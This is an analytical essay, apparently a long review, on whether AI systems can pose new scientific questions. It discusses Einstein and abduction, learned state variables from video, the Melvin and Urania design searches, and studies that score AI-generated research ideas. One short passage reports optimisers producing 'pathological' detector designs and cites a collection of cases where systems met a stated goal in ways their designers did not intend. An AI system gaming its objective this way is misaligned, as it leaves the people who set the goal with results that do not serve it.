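2. Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to reduce. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that heavy and light bodies fall alike. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet.
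3. Such a system would therefore have had no reason to rebuild physics from new axioms.
4. Deduction could not have supplied the axioms, because they are what deduction starts from.
5. They had to come from abduction, which Einstein carried out by imagining what a falling person would feel. Language models have no such experience to draw on.

Zahavy anticipates the reply that a system could look for the simplest theory, and that Einstein's is simpler because it treats gravity and inertia as one thing. He answers that the theory only became simple at the end. Einstein spent years on complicated and mistaken equations, and a system looking for simplicity would have added a planet instead. This is a good objection to a system that only takes steps that bring immediate improvement, but researchers don't have to build one that way.

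The main weakness is between the second and third steps. Newton's theory fitted the measurements, but it contradicted special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. In modern notation, Newton's law relates the gravitational potential $\phi$ to the density of matter $\rho$:

$$\nabla^2\phi = 4\pi G\rho$$

Time does not appear in this equation, so if the sun moved, its pull on the earth would change at the same instant. Special relativity does not allow this, because observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same instant. An event at place $x$ and time $t$ for one observer happens, for another who moves at speed $v$, at

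$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Light takes about 499 seconds to travel from the sun to the earth. For an observer who moves from the sun towards the earth at a tenth of the speed of light, the earth would respond about 50 seconds before the sun moved. One of the two theories has to change, and anyone can see this from the equations without a new measurement. Henri Poincaré was already looking for a law of gravity compatible with relativity in 1905.

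A program that only predicted the positions of planets would miss this conflict. A user could ask a language model trained on the physics of the day, including both theories, to look for contradictions, and it would not need a prediction error to do so. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the scientific literature for inconsistencies could flag a clash between Newton's physics and the constant speed of light, much as it might find a bug in a program. But he expects current models to struggle, because nothing forced physicists to replace Newton's gravity. He adds that finding an error is different from fixing it.

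That concession matters more for formulating problems than for solving them. Once someone has noticed the contradiction, the obvious question is what theory of gravity would agree with special relativity, which Nordström answered. But Einstein also asked why all bodies fall alike. In Newton's theory, they do so because a body's resistance to being pushed exactly matches the pull of gravity on it. Most physicists accepted this match as a fact about the world, but Einstein thought it needed an explanation, just as Black thought there must be a reason snow takes weeks to melt. The match involved no contradiction, so a search for inconsistencies might well have missed it.

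Zahavy also grants that a language model given Einstein's 1915 assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed them for two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could in theory find and correct such an error.

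### Whether a machine needs a simulated body

Zahavy proposes giving AI a world model, a system that simulates how an environment changes. He prefers systems such as Genie, in which an agent can act inside the simulation. For example, it could cut the cable of a lift and see what happens. He thinks video generators such as Google's Veo are not enough, since they show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in their training videos. *Einstein World Models* (2026) similarly proposes that language models call up a simulated scene at a few points in their reasoning, much as they now search the web or run code.

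A simulated lift would show that objects in an accelerating box appear to fall together, but physicists already knew this. Newton pointed out in the *Principia* that bodies accelerated equally along parallel lines move relative to one another as they would without that acceleration. Einstein went further and proposed that the likeness between acceleration and gravity holds for all of physics, including light. A simulator built on Newtonian physics would not show light bending, and one built on relativity would already contain the answer. A world model might help a system notice this likeness, but the system would still have to decide that it was worth turning into a principle.

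It is also unclear whether the idea has to come from bodily experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses how the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations, largely by deduction, from special relativity, quantum field theory and the assumption that a massless particle carries gravity. This is good evidence that deriving the theory doesn't require a body, but weaker evidence about what a machine could have done in 1911, since quantum field theory did not exist then and Feynman knew what he was trying to reach. Zahavy himself says that in mathematics the simulation would explore formal systems, not the physical world. Language models can already manipulate formal systems, so his argument is much weaker there.

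*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* also reports that existing studies find language models less reliable at abduction as problems become more complex or novel. But nobody has established what a system would need in order to do abduction well. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to make Zahavy's claim testable by dividing the jump into four steps, and tests the first two. The experiment took puzzles that models usually answer in a particular way and added conditions that ruled that answer out. Across fourteen models and 259 puzzles, several models dropped the usual answer and found a correct one.

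This shows that a language model isn't limited to its most familiar response. But the puzzles stated the conditions that made the familiar answer wrong. The paper leaves open whether a model could propose the conditions and the range of possible answers itself, as Einstein had to when he decided that a theory of gravity should make falling feel the same as floating in empty space.

### Prediction within a framework

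Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that most machine-learning systems learn to predict data that people have already divided into categories, so they become very good at working within those categories. The essay warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of question.

Its main example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found that they were more common on low ground. He thought this was because bad air collected there, but the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI with Farr's records could have predicted deaths more accurately than he did and still not discovered that the water was to blame.

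This seems right about a system that sees only one table of data. But a language model could also read Farr's opponents. John Snow had argued in print in 1849 that cholera spread through water, and Farr eventually agreed with him. A model that had read both men could have asked whose theory the deaths supported. The argument is stronger for cases like Black's, where nobody had yet written down the distinction needed to ask the question.

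The essay's account of special relativity is harder to answer. Hendrik Lorentz explained the same experiments as Einstein, but he kept the ether, the substance thought to carry light, and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. At first the two theories fitted the known data about equally well. A system judged only on its predictions would have had no reason to ask whether the ether was necessary. Designers could also reward simplicity, but they would have to decide what counts as simple, and Lorentz's supporters did not consider the ether a needless complication.

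*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to agents, which are language models with tools, memory and often a second model as critic. People choose the problem before the agent starts. The agent relies on a model whose training data leaves out most failed experiments, and whose later training favours answers that human raters find familiar. A critic can only choose among the ideas the model produces. In the paper's experiment, 12 leading models from four companies tended to produce similar hypotheses.

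Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 found a crystal whose pattern did not repeat regularly, though accepted theory held that every crystal's did. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded his result because the result contradicted all of the model's training data. This is a guess, and Shechtman's own colleagues were hostile to the result for years, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour people. Better evidence comes from a 2025 study that Bisht and colleagues cite, in which language models doing simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed signs that they should abandon a hypothesis. The models in that study were well behind current ones.

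The strongest reply is that an unlikely idea is still possible. Suppose that a model proposes a certain unorthodox question once in 10,000 attempts. Over 30,000 attempts, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{30000}\approx 0.95$$

Generating 30,000 questions is now practical, but someone would have to recognise the right one. A critic that shares the model's habits would probably reject it. But training can change those habits. Bisht and colleagues themselves describe a 2016 machine-learning model that learned from unpublished failed experiments and then outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. They limit their claim to the natural sciences, where tests are slow and hard to interpret, and accept that AI may work autonomously in mathematics.

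### Physics results from 2026

The best-known AI results in physics from 2026 began with questions people had already asked. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models solved a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. The physicist Andrew Strominger had chosen it partly because he and his colleagues understood it well enough to state it clearly.

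In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). In several cases, physicists first marked its answer wrong and then found mistakes in their own solutions. The problems tested known methods, and each came with a definite question. In Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, the physicist Suvrat Raju says that current models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth studying. The same article describes a researcher who had ChatGPT and Claude choose their own topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The models finished a draft within hours, but people needed weeks to check it.

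A preprint on quantum gravity from 25 November is closer to Einstein's situation because it also addresses a conflict between two successful theories, general relativity and quantum mechanics, with very little data to guide anyone. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra on the preprint's new approach, using about 400 million tokens that OpenAI paid for. Chandrasekaran claims to get finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinities. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt".

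The machine did not discover the conflict between these theories, even if the calculations hold up, because physicists have been trying to reconcile them for decades. Working on an open problem avoids the main weakness of vintage models, since the answer cannot have leaked into the training data. But nobody has the correct theory of quantum gravity to check the machine's work against, whereas Hassabis's testers would have Einstein's finished theory.

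## How machines find variables and designs that people lack concepts for

Language models learn mostly from text, so they get most of their concepts from people. A system that learns from films, measurements or simulations can also draw distinctions that nobody has named. If two situations look alike but turn out differently, the system must represent them differently to predict both outcomes, provided the data contain some trace of the difference. For example, two vessels of ice and water can be at the same temperature yet start to warm at different times. A network that predicts their temperatures must therefore track another quantity, which Black's work identifies as heat.

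### Forcing data through a bottleneck

Researchers encourage a network to find a few important quantities by making it predict through a bottleneck. One part of the network, the encoder $E$, turns an observation $x_t$, which may consist of thousands of numbers, into a short list $z_t$. Another part, the decoder $D$, then predicts the next observation from that list alone:

$$x_t \;\xrightarrow{\;E\;}\; z_t=(z_1,\dots,z_k)\;\xrightarrow{\;D\;}\;\hat x_{t+1}$$

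Training adjusts both parts to reduce the prediction error, without anyone specifying what the $k$ numbers should represent. If the predictions become accurate, these numbers contain everything about the present needed for the prediction. They are then candidates for what physicists call state variables, the quantities that fully describe a system at a given moment.

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, SciNet, which is modelled on the way a physicist works. The network compresses an observation into a few numbers, called the bottleneck, and its decoder uses them to answer a question. For example, SciNet might be given the first few seconds of a particle's motion and have to predict where the particle will be later. The starting position and speed are enough to answer this, so the bottleneck needs only two numbers.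 In one test, the researchers asked about measurements on simple quantum systems and varied the size of the bottleneck. The errors dropped as it grew to two numbers for one system and six for another, the same number that physicists use to describe each system.

In the best-known test, SciNet was trained on simulated weekly positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, where Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. The researchers allowed SciNet to update its stored numbers only by adding a constant each week, and it learned to store combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Each of those angles increases by a fixed amount every week because the simulation used circular orbits.

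Iten and colleagues compare this with Copernicus's conclusion that the planets go round the Sun, but SciNet found convenient variables without establishing which body moves. The same two angles can also describe Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. SciNet's result also depended heavily on the rule about adding a constant, which people chose. Iten and colleagues acknowledge this, and call what makes a representation good "a choice we have to make".

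Researchers also chose the questions SciNet was trained to answer. Its bottleneck only has to keep information that helps answer them, so it may discard anything that matters only for other questions.

### Counting the variables in a film

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find variables in raw video. They published the final version in *Nature Computational Science* in 2022. In a commentary in the same journal, Kramer, in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, explains the method, which has three main steps:

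1. A network learns to predict the next frames of a film through a fairly wide bottleneck. It takes frames in pairs, because a single frame shows where things are but not how fast they are moving.
2. An algorithm estimates how many numbers the system really needs from the way the compressed frames are spread out.
3. A second network squeezes the compressed frames into that many numbers, which the researchers call neural state variables.

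The second step relies on counting neighbours. If the points lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, the number within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows roughly as

$$N(r)\propto r^{\,d}$$

Doubling the distance from a point takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and sixteen times as many in four dimensions. The estimate may not be a whole number, because the data are finite and noisy. Chen and colleagues found that as the bottleneck narrows, the reconstructed frames get worse before it reaches the right size, so narrowing it until the predictions fail would not identify that size.

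The standard test is a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another. Physicists describe it with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. Columbia Engineering (2022), the school where the team did most of the work, reports that the program estimated 4.7 variables. That would normally round to five, but the team rounded its estimates to even numbers, which gives four. Rounding this way makes sense for a mechanical system, where each position comes with a velocity, but people, not the program, supplied that piece of physics.

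The team also gave the program videos of an inflatable "air dancer" outside a car lot, a lava lamp and a fire, for which nobody knows the right number. The counts of eight, eight and 24 stayed the same each time the researchers restarted the program. But they have not held up well under a later check. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, ran the older method again on the same films and compared it with their own method, TIDE:

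| System | Accepted number | Original estimate | Older method, run again | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Air dancer | Unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fire | Unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

The estimates agree well for the pendulums, where the answer was known in advance, but range from 8 to 24 for the fire. So a count that stays the same across restarts may still depend heavily on how the measurement was set up. It also describes only what the camera recorded, and a film of a fire leaves out much of what the gas is doing.

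### Why the variables are not unique

Counting variables is easier than identifying them. According to Columbia Engineering, two of the program's four variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. Chen and his colleagues compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but nothing matched perfectly. The program also produced different variables after each restart, but the same number of them.

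This is what one should expect. Suppose a network predicts well from its variables $z$, and let $h$ be any transformation that can be undone. A second network could store $z'=h(z)$ instead and use the decoder $D'(z')=D(h^{-1}(z'))$. Its predictions would be

$$D'(z')=D\big(h^{-1}(h(z))\big)=D(z)$$

which are the same as before. Prediction error therefore can't favour either set. A network trained on the double pendulum could store the two angles, or their sum and difference, or some tangled mixture of angles and velocities.

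The transformation does have to be reversible. A single pendulum has the same potential energy at equal heights on the left and right, and the same kinetic energy whichever way it is swinging, so the two energies would not be enough to predict the next frame. Zhang and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to say that kinetic and potential energy describe the pendulum just as well as its angle and angular velocity do.

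Lipson, who led the laboratory, wondered whether an alien race would have discovered the same laws of physics, and Columbia Engineering presented the program's findings as "alternative physics". The unmatched variables are much weaker evidence for this than they seem. The four textbook variables already determine everything the double pendulum will do, so any other four numbers that describe its state must be functions of them. The program had described the same states in an unfamiliar way. A fire could be different, because nobody has a complete set of variables for one.

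In Adam Morton's terms, a reversible change of variables adds no asking power, because both sets of variables separate exactly the same possibilities. It does change how easily someone can ask a question. Whether the upper arm is hanging straight down depends on one number in the textbook description, but in a scrambled description it might depend on a relation among all four numbers that nobody would think to ask about.

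### Choosing variables to ask questions in

Later work has mostly tried to make learned variables more usable by adding conditions besides accurate prediction. One condition is smoothness. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) shows that, without such constraints, a network's variables form a highly disorganised space. TIDE penalises variables that jump from one frame to the next, and learns their rule of motion at the same time. Zhang and colleagues, who presented the work at a workshop in 2026, could then use another program to find formulas for the results. One of TIDE's two variables for a single pendulum with angle $\theta$ is approximately

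$$z_0=\big(0.27-0.15\sin(\theta+1.48)\big)\sin(2\theta-0.9)-0.74\sin\theta-0.26$$

This formula is less convenient than $\theta$, but similar searches failed for the older method's variables. For the double pendulum, the average squared error of the fitted formulas fell from 0.26 to 0.007. However, the program wrote them in terms of angles and velocities, so this check works only where people already have good variables. For the fire, Zhang and colleagues could report only that TIDE's variables were smoother, which they had trained it to achieve.

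Another condition is that the variables should obey simple equations. Duke University's *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* describes a method that Samuel Moore, Brian Mann and Chen published in 2025. As ScienceBlog explains, it looks for coordinates in which a system evolves linearly, so that $z_{t+1}=Az_t$ for some fixed matrix $A$. Chen's reason is that scientists already have well-developed theories for such equations. But if $H$ is any invertible matrix, the variables $z'=Hz$ obey

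$$z'_{t+1}=HAH^{-1}z'_t$$

which is just as linear. The condition rules out many descriptions and still leaves infinitely many. It can also conflict with the search for the fewest variables, since making a complicated system linear often takes extra ones.

A film also contains changes that have nothing to do with the system's motion. In *LyTimeT*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) try to make a network ignore moving backgrounds, changing textures and objects that block the view. *Physics from Video* (2026) asks under what conditions a film determines the underlying equation of motion. Its theory allows the encoder to represent the state on an unknown scale, but assumes that the encoder's output otherwise varies smoothly with the state. The paper says this assumption is hard to check from pixels alone and does not claim that every real video meets it.

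Kramer points out that the neural state variables have no units and that an expert still has to interpret them. This matters because a useful variable should transfer to new systems. Energy lets a physicist compare a pendulum with a boiler, but numbers learned from a film of one pendulum may not apply to another pendulum. Zhang and colleagues suggest that networks could carry familiar variables such as angle and speed into new settings. That might help, but it would bring back the human concepts the method was meant to avoid.

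Experiments offer a better test. If someone can change one quantity without changing the others, that is a reason to treat it as a separate variable. A network that only observes a lava lamp doesn't get this evidence. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) explains that methods for finding causes in data often need interventions that isolate one variable at a time, and it tries to weaken this requirement. Being able to change a quantity separately seems the most relevant condition for stating problems, because "what would happen if this were larger?" is a clear question only if "this" can change on its own.

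### The experiment Melvin found

Machines can also produce designs that people do not understand at first, even though every part is familiar. In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, was looking for a way to create a particular quantum state of light. Quanta Magazine reports that he and his fellow students spent months at a blackboard without success. Krenn then gave the problem to his program Melvin, which produced a proposal by the next morning.

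Melvin works largely by trial and error. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) explains that Melvin arranges optical components at random, calculates the resulting quantum state and checks whether it has the properties the user wants. If not, Melvin tries another arrangement. It also adds useful groups of components to its toolbox, so later searches can use each group as a single part.

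Krenn's adviser, Anton Zeilinger, noticed that the proposed arrangement was asymmetric although the state they wanted was symmetric. He thought the students had missed it because they were biased. The experiment took four more years, but it worked. Robert Fickler, one of Krenn's colleagues, thought Melvin had contributed speed more than creative insight. He felt they could have found the design themselves, but acknowledged that they hadn't.

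*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015), the original paper on Melvin, partly supports Fickler. It describes the techniques in Melvin's designs as "highly unfamiliar, but perfectly conceivable". The physicists already had the concepts needed to describe each design and lacked only a reason to try it.

One later design did lead people to a new concept. It produced entanglement, in which particles share a quantum state that cannot be described one particle at a time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Krenn's account of the result, which he had thought impossible. He expected entanglement in at most nine dimensions, or roughly nine distinguishable possibilities for each particle, but Melvin's design exceeded that limit. When people investigated the design, they found that it used a technique of the physicist Leonard Mandel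 that nobody had connected with making entanglement in this way.

The technique uses crystals that each emit photons in pairs. When two crystals send their photons along the same paths, nobody can tell which crystal produced a pair, and the two possibilities combine into one quantum state. Krenn and his colleagues then saw a link to graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Each path becomes a point, and each crystal becomes a line between the two paths its photons enter. To get one photon in every path, the lines for the crystals that fire must touch each point exactly once. Each such set of lines contributes one term to the final state.

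This let physicists restate the question of whether any arrangement of this type would produce a given state as whether a certain graph exists. People came up with both the translation and the question, working from an arrangement that Melvin had supplied.

The translation also made the results of Melvin's successor, Theseus, easier to understand. Scientific American reports that physicists could generalise Melvin's surprising solution as soon as they understood it, but that understanding Melvin's output could take days or weeks. Theseus represents experiments as graphs, and Krenn's group can usually interpret its designs almost immediately.

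### New detectors for gravitational waves

Krenn has since worked on a much larger design problem with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari of LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves. A passing wave slightly stretches one of LIGO's four-kilometre arms and shortens the other, which changes how laser light from the two arms combines. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, a 2023 preprint that *Physical Review X* published in 2025, the three looked for better ways to arrange the lasers and mirrors.

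Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts, each with its own distances, reflectivities and other settings, so there are far too many arrangements to try one by one. The researchers therefore began with a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam of light in two. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so adjusting the settings can gradually turn one layout into another. Their program, Urania, ran about 1,000 searches at once, adjusting the best designs and removing parts that made no difference. The project took roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time.

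The paper reports 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, though its breakdown by purpose adds up to 59. The researchers first optimised Voyager's settings for each purpose, so any remaining advantage should come from the new layout. One design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive to the signals that follow neutron star collisions. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers $4.1^3\approx 69$ times as much space, so it might record about 69 times as many of these events.

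These results come from simulations, and nobody has built the detectors. The main comparisons also leave out thermal noise, one of the largest sources of error in Voyager, which the researchers analyse separately.

Krenn and colleagues examined several of the best designs and could explain a feature that most of them shared. In LIGO, one laser feeds both arms through a beam splitter at the corner of the L. In the new designs, two lasers shine into the arms from the side, and the beam splitter has two outputs. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light has opposite signs in the two outputs, while the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign in both. Closing one output with a mirror then makes the ordinary light cancel and the signal add. One design needs only two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

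The paper also explains some tricks specific to particular designs, but it does not claim to explain every design in the collection. An engineer could still test an unexplained design by building it and measuring its noise. Understanding a trick matters more for knowing whether it would work elsewhere, as happened with Melvin.

### Surprising answers and new questions

In both design projects, people set the problem. The physicists in Vienna specified the quantum state they wanted, and the LIGO team specified the range of frequencies, the limits on laser power and what counted as an improvement. On Tian and Narayanan's scale, these problems are human-formulated, even if the solutions look strange. The same is true when a game-playing program such as AlphaZero finds a new idea in chess, because the rules already define a win.

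Even when the goal is fixed, the search may show that people stated it badly. Krenn and colleagues measured each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies because fewer often produced "pathological" designs. Presumably these did well at the tested frequencies and badly between them. Dharna and colleagues collect many similar cases in which a system met the stated goal in a way its designers did not want. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* notes that people are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting" of these programs, and some of that work is restating the problem.

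Learned variables come closer to supplying a missing concept, because they can separate states of a system that people have no way to describe. But finding a variable is not the same as formulating a question. Someone who learns that describing a fire takes eight numbers, or 24, can ask what those numbers measure and why there are so many, while the network is only trained to predict the next frame. Similarly, Urania searched for detector designs at the frequencies where physicists expected signals from black holes, supernovae and neutron stars, and nothing in its objective would lead it to propose looking for other signals.

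## How to measure whether a machine's question is a good one

Krenn and his colleagues could score each detector design by its sensitivity because they had decided beforehand what counted as an improvement. There is no agreed way to score questions. Researchers have asked experts and language models for ratings, carried out the proposed research, and checked whether scientists later took up the question. Most of these studies test "ideas" or "proposals", which combine a question with a method for answering it, so a low score may reflect a poor method.

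### Ratings before anyone does the work

Krenn's group used expert ratings to judge SciMuse. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes a more controlled comparison. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing, which studies how computers handle human language, wrote their own ideas and reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the human ones.

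Language models can rate far more ideas than experts have time for, but they may weigh criteria differently. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, compared a model's ratings with what researchers later published. One system read papers on a topic before proposing ideas, while another received only the topic's name. Each produced 100 ideas about AI, and a language model rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Jiang then looked for similar papers among 27,589 that appeared between June 2023 and December 2025. Each paper had an impact score

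$$h = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,v$$

where $c$ is its citation count on a scale from 0 to 1, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea received the highest $h$ among the papers it closely resembled, or zero if it resembled none. The system that read papers averaged 0.297 and the other 0.119. Among the first system's ideas, those that the model had rated more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29).

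Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some ideas clearly do sound better than they are, such as a game-theoretic framework for alignment that the judge gave 8 out of 10 although it was too broad to match any paper. However, a truly new idea would also resemble no paper from the next 30 months and score zero, so the judge's ratings would correlate negatively with these scores even if it rated novelty perfectly. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and considers it an acceptable trade-off.

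The test also suffers from data leakage, because the model that generated the ideas had training data up to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but a gap would provide safety only if the training data ended before the period began. One of the best matches was IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that appeared in August 2023, within those six months.

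### Ratings after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas from the earlier rating study. Each of 43 participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing its source. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. These are the average scores out of 10:

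| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The final difference between the two groups is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant when each project counts once.

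Before participants carried out the ideas, reviewers often had to assume that an idea would succeed. One wrote that an AI proposal would be worth publishing if its experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the AI ideas proposed studies with human raters, which participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. For one of these ideas, the proposed study had been a major reason for its high excitement scores. Leaving out all six did not change the finding. The early ratings were also poor predictors of the later ones, for both human and AI ideas.

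This is the best evidence so far that people overrate machine-generated ideas when they judge them on paper. But all the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the result may not apply to other sciences or to current systems. The method is also expensive. The participants' time and the reviews would have cost about $120,000 for 43 ideas at the rates Si and colleagues report.

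The scores measure the quality of methods better than the quality of questions. One reviewer marked an AI idea down because its method hardly improved on a simple alternative. That is a fair criticism of the method, but asking whether a method works can be worthwhile even when the answer is no. If reviewers prefer positive results, scoring questions this way would discourage null hypotheses, which Bao and colleagues found that models already neglect.

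### Scoring old questions against later papers

Researchers can also use the past to find out whether scientists take up a machine's questions. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, an August preprint by an independent researcher, sets out a procedure and applies it to the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system:

1. Choose a cutoff date. The main test used 31 December 2020.
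2. Generate questions from papers published by then, and record which papers each question rests on.
3. Freeze the questions before looking at any later papers, so that nobody can adjust them to fit.
4. Collect the later literature separately. The larger of two tests used 5,754 papers from 2021 to 2026.
5. For each question, retrieve the eight later papers whose titles and abstracts are most similar to it.
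6. Have a judge, in this case GPT-4.1, read those eight abstracts and assign one label for the fate of the question and another for the fate of its premise.

The question can be labeled answered, partially addressed, posed independently but still open, or not addressed. Its premise can be labeled supported, refuted, weakened, still plausible, or not applicable if the question rests on no contestable claim. With a single list of labels, it would be hard to record that scientists had answered a question by refuting its premise.

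This happened with a question about the planet HD 209458 b. A 2017 analysis had found surprisingly little water in its atmosphere, and the question was whether the shortage was real or an artefact of the analysis. Three later analyses found about as much water as expected from the Sun's composition. The judge therefore labelled the question answered and its premise refuted.

Mao uses "premise" more loosely than Belnap and Steel use "presupposition". The question about HD 209458 b has a true answer even though the planet isn't short of water, so it presupposes nothing false in Belnap and Steel's sense. The system's first draft of the question did presuppose the shortage. The people who reworded it before the freeze already knew the literature from after 2020. Mao published a log of their edits, but readers can't tell from it how much hindsight influenced the changes.

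The larger test compared automatic ways of generating questions, with 125 questions from each. The random template produces a question about whether the main result of a randomly chosen paper is robust, and another template does the same for highly cited papers. In direct prompting, GPT-4.1 reads a sample of abstracts and proposes the most valuable open questions. In the "evidence structure" methods, a program finds two conflicting abstracts, such as one that reports a chemical on a planet and another that reports no sign of it, and either a fixed template or GPT-4.1 turns the conflict into a question.

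| Method | Engaged at all | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Highly cited papers | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Direct prompting | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Evidence structure, fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Evidence structure, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

The first column is a weak measure of quality. "Engaged" covers every outcome except "not addressed", and in a busy field even a question about a randomly chosen result has a 73% chance of some follow-up. Direct prompting scores highest on this measure because its questions are broad. Only 5% name a particular planet or other object, compared with 95% of the questions that GPT-4.1 worded from conflicting abstracts. A question such as "How can we better understand exoplanet atmospheres?" would count as engaged every time.

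The judge is also generous. When Mao gave it papers retrieved for a different question, it still reported engagement 20% of the time.

The other columns are more informative, and methods that start from evidence do better on them. Part of that advantage is built in, because when two papers contradict each other, settling the matter will usually refute one of them. The two evidence-structure methods used the same conflicts, yet GPT-4.1's questions produced about five times as many refuted premises as the template's. Presumably GPT-4.1's sharper wording made it easier for the judge to recognise an answer, so these rates partly measure how well the questions are worded. Such wording is still a merit in a question if Hamblin was right that knowing what a question means is knowing what would count as an answer.

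GPT-4.1 was trained on papers from after 2020, a problem that vintage models are meant to avoid. Mao therefore repeated the test with about 50 questions per method at each of four cutoffs, including 2024, when the judging period began after the model's training data ended. Questions that GPT-4.1 worded from conflicting abstracts led to refuted premises about 10% of the time both before and after that point, so memory probably doesn't explain their success. Direct prompting produced only two refuted premises in 200 questions, both with the 2010 cutoff. This is weak evidence about what language models can do, because Mao tried only one prompt on one model, which is now well behind the best.

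### Whether raters agree

The labels themselves are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Mao measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

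Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Two human raters labelled the same 90 questions. One was a professional annotation team. The other was a non-expert, the first author of one of the systems under test, who did not know which system had produced each question. They agreed on a little over 40% of the questions, when chance would have given roughly 30%:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.42-0.30}{1-0.30}\approx 0.17$$

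Two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed on 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. Each model's kappa with the professional team was only 0.21. Researchers often check an AI judge by comparing it with another AI judge, which here would have made the labels look much more reliable than the comparison with human raters did. The models may agree because they learned from similar text, in which case they could share mistakes.

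Mao blames the labels, since two careful people could not apply them consistently either. It is hard to say when a question has been "partially addressed". The 39% figure therefore depends on how GPT-4.1 applies the label "answered", and would change with a different judge.

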